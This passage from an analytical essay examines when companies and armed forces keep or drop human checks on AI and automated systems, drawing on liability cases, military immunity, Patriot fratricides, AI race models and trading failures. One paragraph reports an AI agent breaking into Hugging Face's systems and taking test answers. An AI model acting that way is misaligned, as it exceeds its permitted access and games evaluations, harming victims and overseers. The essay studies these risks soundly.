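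Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement over a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In August 2025 a jury found the company 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the awards as $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two awards are Tesla's share of the total harm, which the jury valued at about $129 million. With the punitive damages, Tesla owes about 1.9 times that total.

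The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was pending in July in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of those three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The cut would lower the cost share to about 1.3, and a reversal would lower it to zero.

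The cost share of 1.9 comes from one successful case. If one such crash in ten ended in a verdict like this and the other nine cost Tesla nothing, the average cost share would be 0.19. A payment that may come due seven years after the crash also influences a manager less than this quarter's sales target.

The remaining 67% of the blame went to McGee, the human check on Autopilot. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame for a system over which he had limited control. McGee had more control than most, since he could have watched the road. But the apportionment shows how a company can benefit from nominal oversight, since it may pay less in damages with an inattentive person formally in charge than with nobody in charge. Punitive damages work against this, because a company that encourages its customers to relax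 can have to pay heavily for it. The jury had heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, which Tesla had used to sell the feature.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had no driver of its own to blame when one of its cars injured a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver in another car hit the woman first and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, partly because the company had not been open with regulators about the dragging. State and federal fines came to about $2 million, and the press reported a settlement with the woman of $8 million to $12 million.

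Losing the permits cost much more. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. General Motors cited the expense of expansion and growing competition, so the accident was only part of the reason. But the company's own loss, M, was potentially hundreds of times larger than any damages a court would have ordered for one injured pedestrian.

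This also weakens one of Sullivan's contrasts. Sullivan notes that the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing companies in 2025, and says no business would accept the losses this implies. But General Motors lost over twelve times the combined value of those contracts on a single venture, so companies can also waste money on a military scale. The difference is that General Motors' shareholders could see the loss and sell their shares.

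Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. The best known came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. A federal judge allowed most of her case to proceed in 2025, including claims that the app was a defective product. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s later that year, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. It declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had once valued it at a billion dollars, according to Futurism's report on the filing. In December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for a little over $32 million, subject to court approval.

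The restriction on minors came while the lawsuits were under way, which shows that lawsuits can lead to a safeguard. The bankruptcy does not establish that the lawsuits ruined the company.

### Harm that companies do not pay for

Liability also cannot make a company pay more than it has. If a company with $32 million in assets causes $1 billion of harm, it can pay for at most 3.2% of that harm, whatever a court orders. Bankruptcy sales usually free the buyer from old claims, and Character.AI expects its service to keep running under the new owner. A product can therefore survive even when the debts it created bankrupt its maker, which makes business failure less effective at removing harmful products from the market.

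The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. If a developer were insolvent, the bill would sometimes require the company using its AI system to be liable in its place. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that this company could then try to recover the developer's share. A hospital or bank would then have good reason to ask whether its AI supplier could survive a lawsuit.

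Contracts can also reduce the share of the cost that a company pays. A company may require customers to waive claims or take them to private arbitration, and a developer may require the businesses that use its model to cover its legal costs. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model law that would void such terms for the most advanced developers. Waivers bind only people who agreed to them, so in this one respect a bystander like Benavides is better off than a customer.

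Many victims never claim. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including fees and interest. But most people would not fight an airline for over a year for that sum. If one affected customer in a hundred does, the airline pays for about 1% of the harm.

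In a lawsuit that began in 2023, patients accuse the American health insurer UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off care for elderly people. They allege that about nine in ten appeals against its refusals succeed, but that only about 0.2% of customers appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides what it covers. If only 0.2% of the invented insurer's customers appealed, and only they got their money, its check would be worth $1.20 a claim instead of $81. The check costs $20, so the insurer would drop it. The original assumption that the insurer bears 80% of the harm is therefore generous wherever customers are ill, old or unaware that a machine made a mistake.

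Some victims do not know whom to sue. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realise its own agent was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The agent took only test answers. A smaller victim might never have traced the intruder, in which case OpenAI would have borne none of the harm.

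### Why armed forces rarely pay

By default, states have sovereign immunity, which means nobody can sue them without their consent. The United States gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 but kept several exceptions, including claims arising from the combatant activities of its forces in wartime and claims that arise in foreign countries. Both exceptions usually apply when an American missile destroys a family's house by mistake.

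Foreign courts offer victims little help. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. The same immunity would certainly cover harm caused by a software error.

The combatant-activities exception has already blocked a lawsuit over a highly automated weapon system. In July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Relatives of the victims sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. The court treated the fighting in the Gulf as a war, although Congress had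 not declared one.

Soldiers also can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, because the Supreme Court barred such suits in *Feres v. United States* (1950). When a soldier dies, the family receives compensation whether or not anyone was at fault, including a $100,000 death payment, a pension and usually life insurance of up to $500,000. This is far more than most foreign civilians get, but the amount doesn't rise when the army was careless, so it gives the army no added incentive to be careful.

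The Feres rule is a choice that other countries have made differently, and armed forces can function without it. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the families of British soldiers pursue claims over poor equipment and training. One of the soldiers had died in Iraq when another British tank fired on his tank, and his family blamed the army for not supplying technology to identify friendly vehicles.

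A soldier's family might sue the manufacturer instead. David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter pilot, drowned in 1983 because he could not open the escape hatch, which opened outward against the water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how this rule applies to a system that learns from data, because nobody can specify precisely what such a system will do. AI suppliers might therefore be easier to sue than suppliers of conventional equipment. The third condition also gives suppliers a reason to tell the government about dangers they know of.

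If a case gets past these obstacles, the government can still invoke the state secrets privilege. The Supreme Court accepted it in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The report, declassified decades later, described poor maintenance and contained no obvious military secrets.

Even a successful lawsuit might not change the army's incentives much, because a permanent Treasury account called the Judgment Fund pays most large court awards against federal agencies. The United States as a whole could pay a larger share of the cost of harm while the army's own share hardly changed.

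### Voluntary payments and "war torts"

Armed forces do sometimes pay for harm without admitting liability. American commanders in Iraq could usually offer up to $2,500 for a death. After a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the United States paid each victim's family about $6,000. If a life is worth $10 million, as in the hypothetical strike, these payments give cost shares of 0.025% and 0.06%, so the 0.1% used in that example was, if anything, too high.

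Iran did better for its citizens by taking the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, or about $249,000 each. That is a cost share of 2.5%, roughly twice what the invented army would need to keep its check. The settlement took eight years and required a government willing to bring the case. A family whose government is weak, hostile to them or allied with the attacker can't expect the same.

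Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, wants to make such payments mandatory. She argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon could do something that would be a war crime if a person had intended it. If nobody had, no one could be convicted, so she proposed that the state should have to pay, much as a company pays for harm caused by a dangerous product. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful acts, so that a state would compensate civilians for harm even if its soldiers had obeyed every rule.

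Critics may fear that such payments would put a price on killing civilians, and that rich countries would pay it and carry on. But countries now pay close to nothing, and prosecutors could still bring charges for war crimes. An enemy who hides among civilians could also increase the amount the other side owes. This is a serious problem, although a tribunal could reduce payments where the enemy had deliberately put people in danger.

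The hardest objection to Crootof's proposal is that states would have to agree to it. The states that fight most have the most to lose, and a careful state that joined would pay while a ruthless one stayed out. The proposal is therefore unlikely to raise any major power's cost share soon. Even modest payments could have an effect, however. In the invented case, about $118,000 for each mistaken strike would be enough to keep the human check, if the money came out of the army's budget.

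### Customers, allies and strangers

Dissatisfied customers who never go to court can still complain or leave, and this is often a company's quickest signal that something has gone wrong. But customers complain or leave over what annoys them, and a human check can annoy them more than an occasional error does.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) tracked how people used Claude Code when it still asked for permission by default. New users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many had apparently switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which may be better oversight.

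Market pressure therefore favours dropping approval prompts while keeping the ability to stop the system. This seems reasonable when the files are the programmer's own, because the person who waives the check will suffer most of the damage. But when Claude Code's users choose speed, they also create a risk for people whose data is on the servers it can reach, and nobody asks those people.

Some complaints reach armed forces quickly, even though they have no customers. Soldiers report faults through the chain of command, bereaved families write to legislators, and allies can threaten to withdraw their forces. But a villager who has lost relatives in an air strike may not know which country's aircraft dropped the bomb. The Pentagon set up offices to investigate and reduce civilian harm after 2022, but by 2025 its new leaders were moving to close them, and foreign civilians had no vote to use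 in objecting.

The Patriot air-defence system gives some idea of how an army reacts when its errors kill people it has to listen to. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile aimed at its radar. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen in the jet. The next day, an American F-16's instruments showed a Patriot radar as a threat, and the pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

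After the loss of the Tornado, crews became more cautious and kept some launchers on standby, but this safeguard failed within days. On 2 April a Patriot system reported another missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer told the battery to make its launchers ready, probably as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

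British and American investigators then examined the failures in detail. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot relied too heavily on automatic operation and that crews had learned to trust its software. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq its batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Even a tiny rate of misidentification would therefore endanger more friends than enemies. The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to match. The Army also had the psychologist John Hawley study how Patriot crews worked with automation. In 2017 he was still warning that their training was inadequate.

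Within two years, the deaths of allies and Americans had led officials to argue for more human oversight. The deaths of other foreigners can also bring reform. After Flight 655, the US Navy began a large research programme on how crews make decisions under stress, and its investigators recommended better displays. But that case involved 290 deaths in an airliner and worldwide attention, whereas the deaths of two British airmen were enough in 2003.

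The Patriot case also limits Horowitz's argument that armed forces take care with weapons that can kill their own people. A mistaken shot could kill a friendly pilot, but failing to stop a real missile could kill the crew and the troops behind them. Delay therefore looked extremely dangerous, and the human check was weak even though nobody doubted the value of the lives at stake.

### Estimates for four groups

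These cases suggest the following rough values. For civilians, a life again counts as $10 million.

| Who suffers from the error | Cost share, a | Own loss, M |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Near 1 for a serious injury that they can prove; often below 0.05 for small financial losses | A few hundred dollars for one lost customer; possibly the whole business after a scandal |
| Bystanders harmed by a company | Above 1 in a case like Benavides, perhaps 0.2 on average for serious injuries; near 0 for harm that nobody traces | Small, unless a regulator stops the business, as with Cruise |
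| An army's own troops | Near 0 in American courts | $1 million to more than $10 million for each death, plus equipment |
| Enemy civilians | Usually 0 to 0.0006; 0.025 for Flight 655 | Small in a war between states; larger in a counterinsurgency |

The averages for companies are guesses, because most settlements are confidential and most small losses go unrecorded. The figure for troops is firmer, because RAND, a research institute that works closely with the US armed forces, estimated in 2019 that training one fighter pilot costs between $5.6 million and $10.9 million. Allied troops belong near the row for a country's own troops, since their deaths endanger the alliance even though another country paid to train them.

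Companies look most likely to drop a check when each error does little harm to someone who will not complain. If a single error does $1 million of harm and the insurer's other numbers stay the same, the check is worth keeping as long as the insurer pays at least 0.4% of that harm, which ordinary lawsuits could easily make it do. If an error does $20,000 of harm, the insurer would have to pay 19%, and lawsuits often will not make it pay that much. A robotaxi company therefore has more to fear from a bad accident than an insurer has from thousands of wrong refusals.

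For an army, who is harmed matters more than how much harm is done. If the hypothetical strike system's errors killed friendly pilots who each cost $5.6 million to train, the check would be worth $168,000 per strike. If they killed civilians whose families each received $6,000, it would be worth $1,680, about a third of its $5,050 cost.

Civilian deaths can still hurt an army that needs the population's help. In a 2010 study of Afghanistan, the political scientist Luke Condra and colleagues found that a typical incident in which international forces killed or injured civilians, with two casualties, led to about six more violent incidents in the district over the next six weeks. If those attacks cost the invented army $200,000 in casualties and equipment, that alone would push its own loss past the $158,000 at which it keeps its check. The same army would have much less reason to keep the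 check if it were fighting a foreign state from a distance and didn't need to win over the people it was bombing.

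## Repeated competition and contests decided once

In the invented strike, the army's human check was worth $1,800 and the reviewer cost only $50, so whether the army kept the check depended on what it would lose by waiting. This delay cost, d, is roughly the chance that the delay changes the result of a contest multiplied by what the organisation would lose if it did. The figures below are invented, and two of them reproduce the delay costs used earlier.

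| Decision that waits for a person | Chance that the delay matters | What is then lost | Delay cost, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | 2.5% | A customer worth $200 | $5 |
| Strike on a building | 0.01% | Equipment worth $1 million | $100 |
| Strike on a launcher that may move | 0.5% | Equipment worth $1 million | $5,000 |
| Strike on a launcher about to fire at an air base | 10% | Aircraft worth $100 million | $10 million |

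The army keeps the check at $100, although it pays for almost none of the harm. If it paid for all of the harm, the check would be worth $301,500, so the army would still drop it at $10 million.

Much depends on whether the contest continues afterwards. People often assume that markets, where it does, forgive caution and that wars punish it.

### How repetition can protect a check

Suppose two insurers would each gain by dropping a check, but both would be better off if they both kept it than if they both dropped it. If both keep it, each earns R = 3 a year. If only one drops it, that insurer takes customers from the other and earns T = 5, while the other earns nothing. If both drop it, neither is faster than its rival, both make more errors, and each earns P = 1. In a single year, each insurer does better by dropping the check whatever the other does.

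If they compete every year, each can threaten to drop its check for good once the other does. Let w be the weight that managers put on next year's earnings compared with this year's. It is lower if they are impatient or think the competition may end. An insurer that keeps the check earns R every year, worth R / (1 − w) in total. One that drops it earns T once and P ever after, worth T + wP / (1 − w). Keeping the check is at least as good when:

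w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A manager who values next year's dollar at 90 cents and is sure that both firms will still be competing has a w of 0.9 and keeps the check. If the same manager sees a 50% chance that the competition will be over by then, w falls to 0.45 and the manager drops the check.

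The threat works only if the rival notices. If the rival has a chance q of noticing each year, the threshold for w becomes (T − R) / [(T − R) + q(R − P)], which here is 1 / (1 + q). At q = 0.5, w must be at least 0.67. At q = 0.1, it must be at least 0.91, and the patient manager drops the check after all. A change to nominal oversight is especially hard to notice. An insurer that cuts its reviewers' time from ten minutes to twenty seconds can still truthfully advertise that a person approves every claim.

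Repeated competition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two insurers that have both dropped the check may never restore it, since neither gains by doing so alone. With twenty insurers, the threat of retaliation is also poorly targeted, because punishing one cheat means dropping a check that protects everybody's customers. AI executives who call for a common slowdown face the same difficulty.

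### A race that somebody wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a contest decided once, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.7 instead of 1 adds 0.3 to its score but runs a 30% risk of disaster if it wins.

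Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its hostility to that rival, so a team with a hostility of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, each team weighs two effects of cutting safety slightly. The cut makes it more likely to win, which matters more when hostility is high and skill counts for little. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and with n equal teams that is only one case in n. The effects balance when:

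safety = μ / (n × hostility)

If the right-hand side is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that the largest possible gap in skill counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
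|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, hostility 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, hostility 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, hostility 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, hostility 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Hostility between teams raises the risk, as expected. Less obviously, making teams' skill levels public can raise it too. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When every team's skill is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are highly skilled.

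More rivals usually increase the risk, but it can fall when teams know only their own skill. If μ is 4 and hostility is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two such teams and 4.0% with five, because the best of five is less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

Armed forces are generally more hostile to their rivals than companies are, but most wars have two sides, while a market can have many. In the table, two bitter enemies who know each other's skill face a 42% risk, and five companies half as hostile face a 45% risk. Nobody has measured hostility on this scale, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Still, a crowded market can be at least as dangerous as a war, even though its competitors are less hostile.

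The model leaves out customers, courts and second attempts, and it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. Commenters in the online discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator and pointed out that an AI may need some kinds of safety to work at all. Horowitz makes a similar point about weapons.

Secrecy has opposite effects in the two models. In one, the race is safer when rivals hide their skill from each other. In the other, a rival that can hide whether a check is still in place can cheat without being caught. Ideally, rivals would be able to inspect each other's safeguards without learning each other's strength, but armed forces tend to hide both.

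### How often firms and states get another chance

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist, observed in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states die far less often than firms. He would have bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. The Soviet Union, also on his list of likely survivors, broke up twelve years later, but he was right about the general pattern. About half of new American businesses close within five years, while very few states have disappeared through conquest since 1945.

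Selection by failure is therefore weak for an army at peace, which can keep a bad practice for decades. Waltz argued that states nevertheless grow alike because they copy whichever rival is most successful. Barry Posen traced one case in *Nationalism, the Mass Army, and Military Power* (1993). Revolutionary France raised huge armies of motivated citizens, and Prussia adopted much of the French system after France crushed the Prussian army in 1806. In an earlier book on the years between the world wars, Posen found that armed forces seldom reform themselves in peacetime and that worried civilian leaders often have to push them to change.

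An army that copies another army, like a company that copies a competitor, can see how fast a system works more easily than how often it is wrong. A foreign general can read how quickly AI produced targets in Gaza, but can't easily find out how many of them were wrong. Imitation could also preserve a human check, if the army that others copy writes one into its manuals and builds it into the equipment it exports.

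In a long war, contests repeat quickly. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, units faced the same enemy week after week for years, and both sides kept changing their drones and software in response. Ukraine introduced a scheme that lets units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on more drones, so units that hit more targets gain equipment, much as profitable firms can expand. An army learns much more from this process about how to hit the enemy than about whom it has hit by mistake.

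Enemies can restrain each other if they meet often enough. Axelrod drew on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's research into the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks sometimes fired at fixed hours and aimed to miss. If one side attacked in earnest, the other replied in kind. Those soldiers could see where the shells fell, but an army can't see whether a person approved an enemy drone's target, so q is close to zero. An army whose operators' links are jammed also has its own reasons to do without approval. Repetition in war speeds up learning, but it protects a human check much less than it might between two insurers who can observe each other.

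Some companies may believe that their contest is about to end. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that a company or country with a temporary lead in AI might make it permanent by securing scarce minerals, filing patents on a vast scale or shaping regulation in its favor. In one of their examples, two economies follow the same accelerating path, with one a single period ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's at first and about 150 times as large one period later.

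A prize like that raises T for the insurers. If T is 50 instead of 5 and nothing else changes, w must be at least 0.96, and few managers are that patient. Managers act on what they believe, so the lead doesn't have to be decisive to have this effect. An AI company that expects the race to be over in two years may be under more pressure to skip a safety review than an army that expects no war this decade.

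*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. On average, the experts gave a 16.6% chance that competition between AI developers or "state-like actors" would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to 10% or less if governments and companies took practical precautions. Because the question covered companies and states together, the estimates don't show which the experts feared more.

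### Two failures at machine speed

Competition that has repeated for years can still go wrong within minutes. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs traded the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the company's program sell faster. The price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes.

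The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The price stabilised and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program carried on until 2:51, by then selling into a rising market. Some individual shares fared worse, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. According to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010), nearly 21,000 trades were later cancelled.

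People still disagree about how much to blame the fastest traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) studied records of individual trades and concluded that these traders made the crash worse but didn't cause it. They recommend short automatic pauses followed by an orderly reopening. No person could have reviewed each trade in time, so useful human oversight meant deciding in advance when the machines must stop.

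Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had made no such decision about one of its most important systems. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, describes a series of missing checks. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the function that signalled to this code when an order was complete, but they did not retest the code.

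When the market opened on 1 August, the old code began filling 212 customer orders repeatedly, making 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there too. A monitoring screen showed the firm's positions, but the oversight it provided was nominal because it raised no alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

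Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The fine was only $12 million, so nearly all of its incentive to prevent the failure came from its own loss, M. If a second technician's review had cost $1,000, it would have been worth paying for even with a 1 in 460,000 chance of preventing the loss. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after staff left test data in a live system. It fixed that fault without asking what else could go wrong. Repetition gives a firm the chance to learn from its mistakes but doesn't ensure that it will. A group of investors rescued Knight, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

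Regulators learned more steadily. The market-wide halts introduced after the 1987 crash were not triggered in 2010 because the first required a 10% fall. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the SEC lowered that threshold to 7%. Exchanges also began pausing trading in individual shares in 2010, but a single mistaken trade could set off a pause. From April 2013 they instead used price bands, which block trades too far from the recent average price and pause trading if the share stays at the edge of the band.

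Exchanges adjusted the price bands repeatedly, including after a turbulent day in August 2015. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made them permanent, citing evidence that they had reduced extreme price swings. These nine years of trial and correction were possible because the market reopened every morning.

In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits before they reached the market. The rule was in force when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. The case against Knight was the first brought under the rule, and together with Knight's $460 million loss, it gave other brokers a reason to reread the rule.

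### What could stop a flash war

In *Foreign Policy* (2018), Scharre warned of a "flash war." Such a war could start when one side's system mistakes a harmless movement for an attack and fires, and the other side's system detects the shot and fires back. Each response is reasonable given the last one, but the fighting spreads before anyone finds the original mistake. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash only costs money. Missile strikes, unlike trades, can't be cancelled the next day.

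The danger exists even without fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China in which neither side had used such weapons. People can approve every step and still lose control if each person has only minutes to decide and relies on a machine for information about what the enemy is doing.

No flash war has happened, and the comparison with trading is weaker where physical limits slow the fighting. Ships take hours to move, launchers run out of missiles, and even a fast missile leaves more time to react than a trading program does. The comparison fits cyberattacks and close-range drone fighting much better, because there the speed of decisions limits the speed of the fight.

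Nobody can halt two armies as an exchange halts trading, so Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, a treaty that would build the halt into every military AI system. The systems would measure escalation by, for example, the number of combatants and fronts. If it rose too quickly, all sides' systems would pause or scale back attacks while their sensors kept working. Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the inspection of chemical weapons as a precedent, but software is harder to inspect than shells because an army could delete a few lines of it the night before attacking. They acknowledge that an aggressor might also take what it wanted slowly enough not to trigger the halt. Their answer, which a defender may not accept, is that the defender's short-term losses may be better than a wider war.

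Hotlines require less of governments. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages in the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. A hotline lets leaders explain an accident before they order the next attack, and it costs almost nothing. But people can't communicate fast enough to stop the first exchange of fire, and a hotline only works if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

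Agreed limits on behaviour have a better record when each side can see whether the other obeys them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would stop manoeuvring dangerously near each other and simulating attacks. The two navies met constantly, could watch each other and held regular reviews, which made conditions close to ideal for cooperation in a repeated game. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles and vessels in 2021. It could set how close an uncrewed ship may come to a foreign one, a limit that can be checked by radar without either side revealing its software. Such limits are most useful in peacetime and in a crisis. Once a war has begun, a side that expects to lose the war has little reason to protect future cooperation.

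An army can also limit its own systems without anyone else's agreement, much as the rule Knight broke required brokers to limit theirs. For example, a defensive battery could be allowed to fire five missiles before it had to wait for an officer's approval. The limit might stop one false alarm from becoming a battle, but an enemy who learned it could send more targets than the battery could fire at before it had to wait.

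## Secrecy and testing against an opponent

An officer who sets such a limit has to estimate how often the battery will mistake an aircraft for a missile, and how often its crew would notice. These are the machine's error rate, e, and the reviewer's catch rate, h. An organisation can measure both by testing a system before using it, or learn them later from the failures it discovers.

Errors are hard to count when they are rare. Suppose a system gets through n trials without an error. The highest error rate that remains plausible, u, is the one at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

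(1 − u)^n = 0.05

After ten trials without an error, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%. After 100 the limit is 3%, and after 1,200 it is 0.25%. The invented insurer's check costs more than it saves once the error rate, e, is below about 0.25%, so the insurer should want some 1,200 clean trials before dropping the check. It can run them cheaply on old claims whose right answers it knows. The invented army needs far less evidence. It pays for so little of the harm that its check is worth keeping only if the system is wrong more than 28% of the time, and ten clean trials would make that unlikely. An organisation that pays for little of the harm it causes therefore has little reason to measure it.

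Testers measure h by giving reviewers errors that the testers already know about, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in Claude Code. Catch rates in such tests can be very low. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover US government testers had tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints, and that screeners missed them in 67 of 70 attempts, a catch rate of about 4%. A company can slip known errors into its reviewers' ordinary work every week. An army can do the same in exercises, but reviewers in an exercise are not as tired or frightened as they would be in a war.

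Once a system is in use, the organisation learns nothing from errors that nobody notices and suffers no penalty for them. If fewer than about a quarter of the system's errors came to light, the insurer would drop its check, and its records would appear to justify the decision.

### The Pentagon's test office

Armed forces measure e and h together in operational testing. After engineers check that a weapon meets its specifications, ordinary soldiers use it under realistic conditions, often with other troops playing the enemy. The trial therefore exposes the crew's mistakes as well as the machine's. US law generally bars a major weapon from full production until these trials are complete.

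The services that buy the weapons also run most of the trials, and they usually want their programmes to survive. In 1983 Congress therefore created an independent office under a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. In a letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) cites the scandals behind that decision, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed tests. The defence secretary cancelled the gun in 1985, after the Pentagon spent about $1.8 billion on it.

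In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* notes that only 106 of the 126 were filled. The number had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concludes that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list.

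The office gained new units for cyber and space but lost the one that handled emerging technologies. Its staff also reported a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming an enemy's radios and sensors. Both gaps matter for AI weapons. For about two months, the remaining staff could not access the central store of test data, because the order had ended a research institute's contract to manage it.

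The office's oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes a year earlier. Some of the missing programmes had finished testing or merged with others, so the fall overstates the loss of scrutiny. The low coverage of fast-track programmes is more worrying. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets a weapon skip many of the usual steps, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen that coverage. Staff told GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid trials the law would otherwise require.

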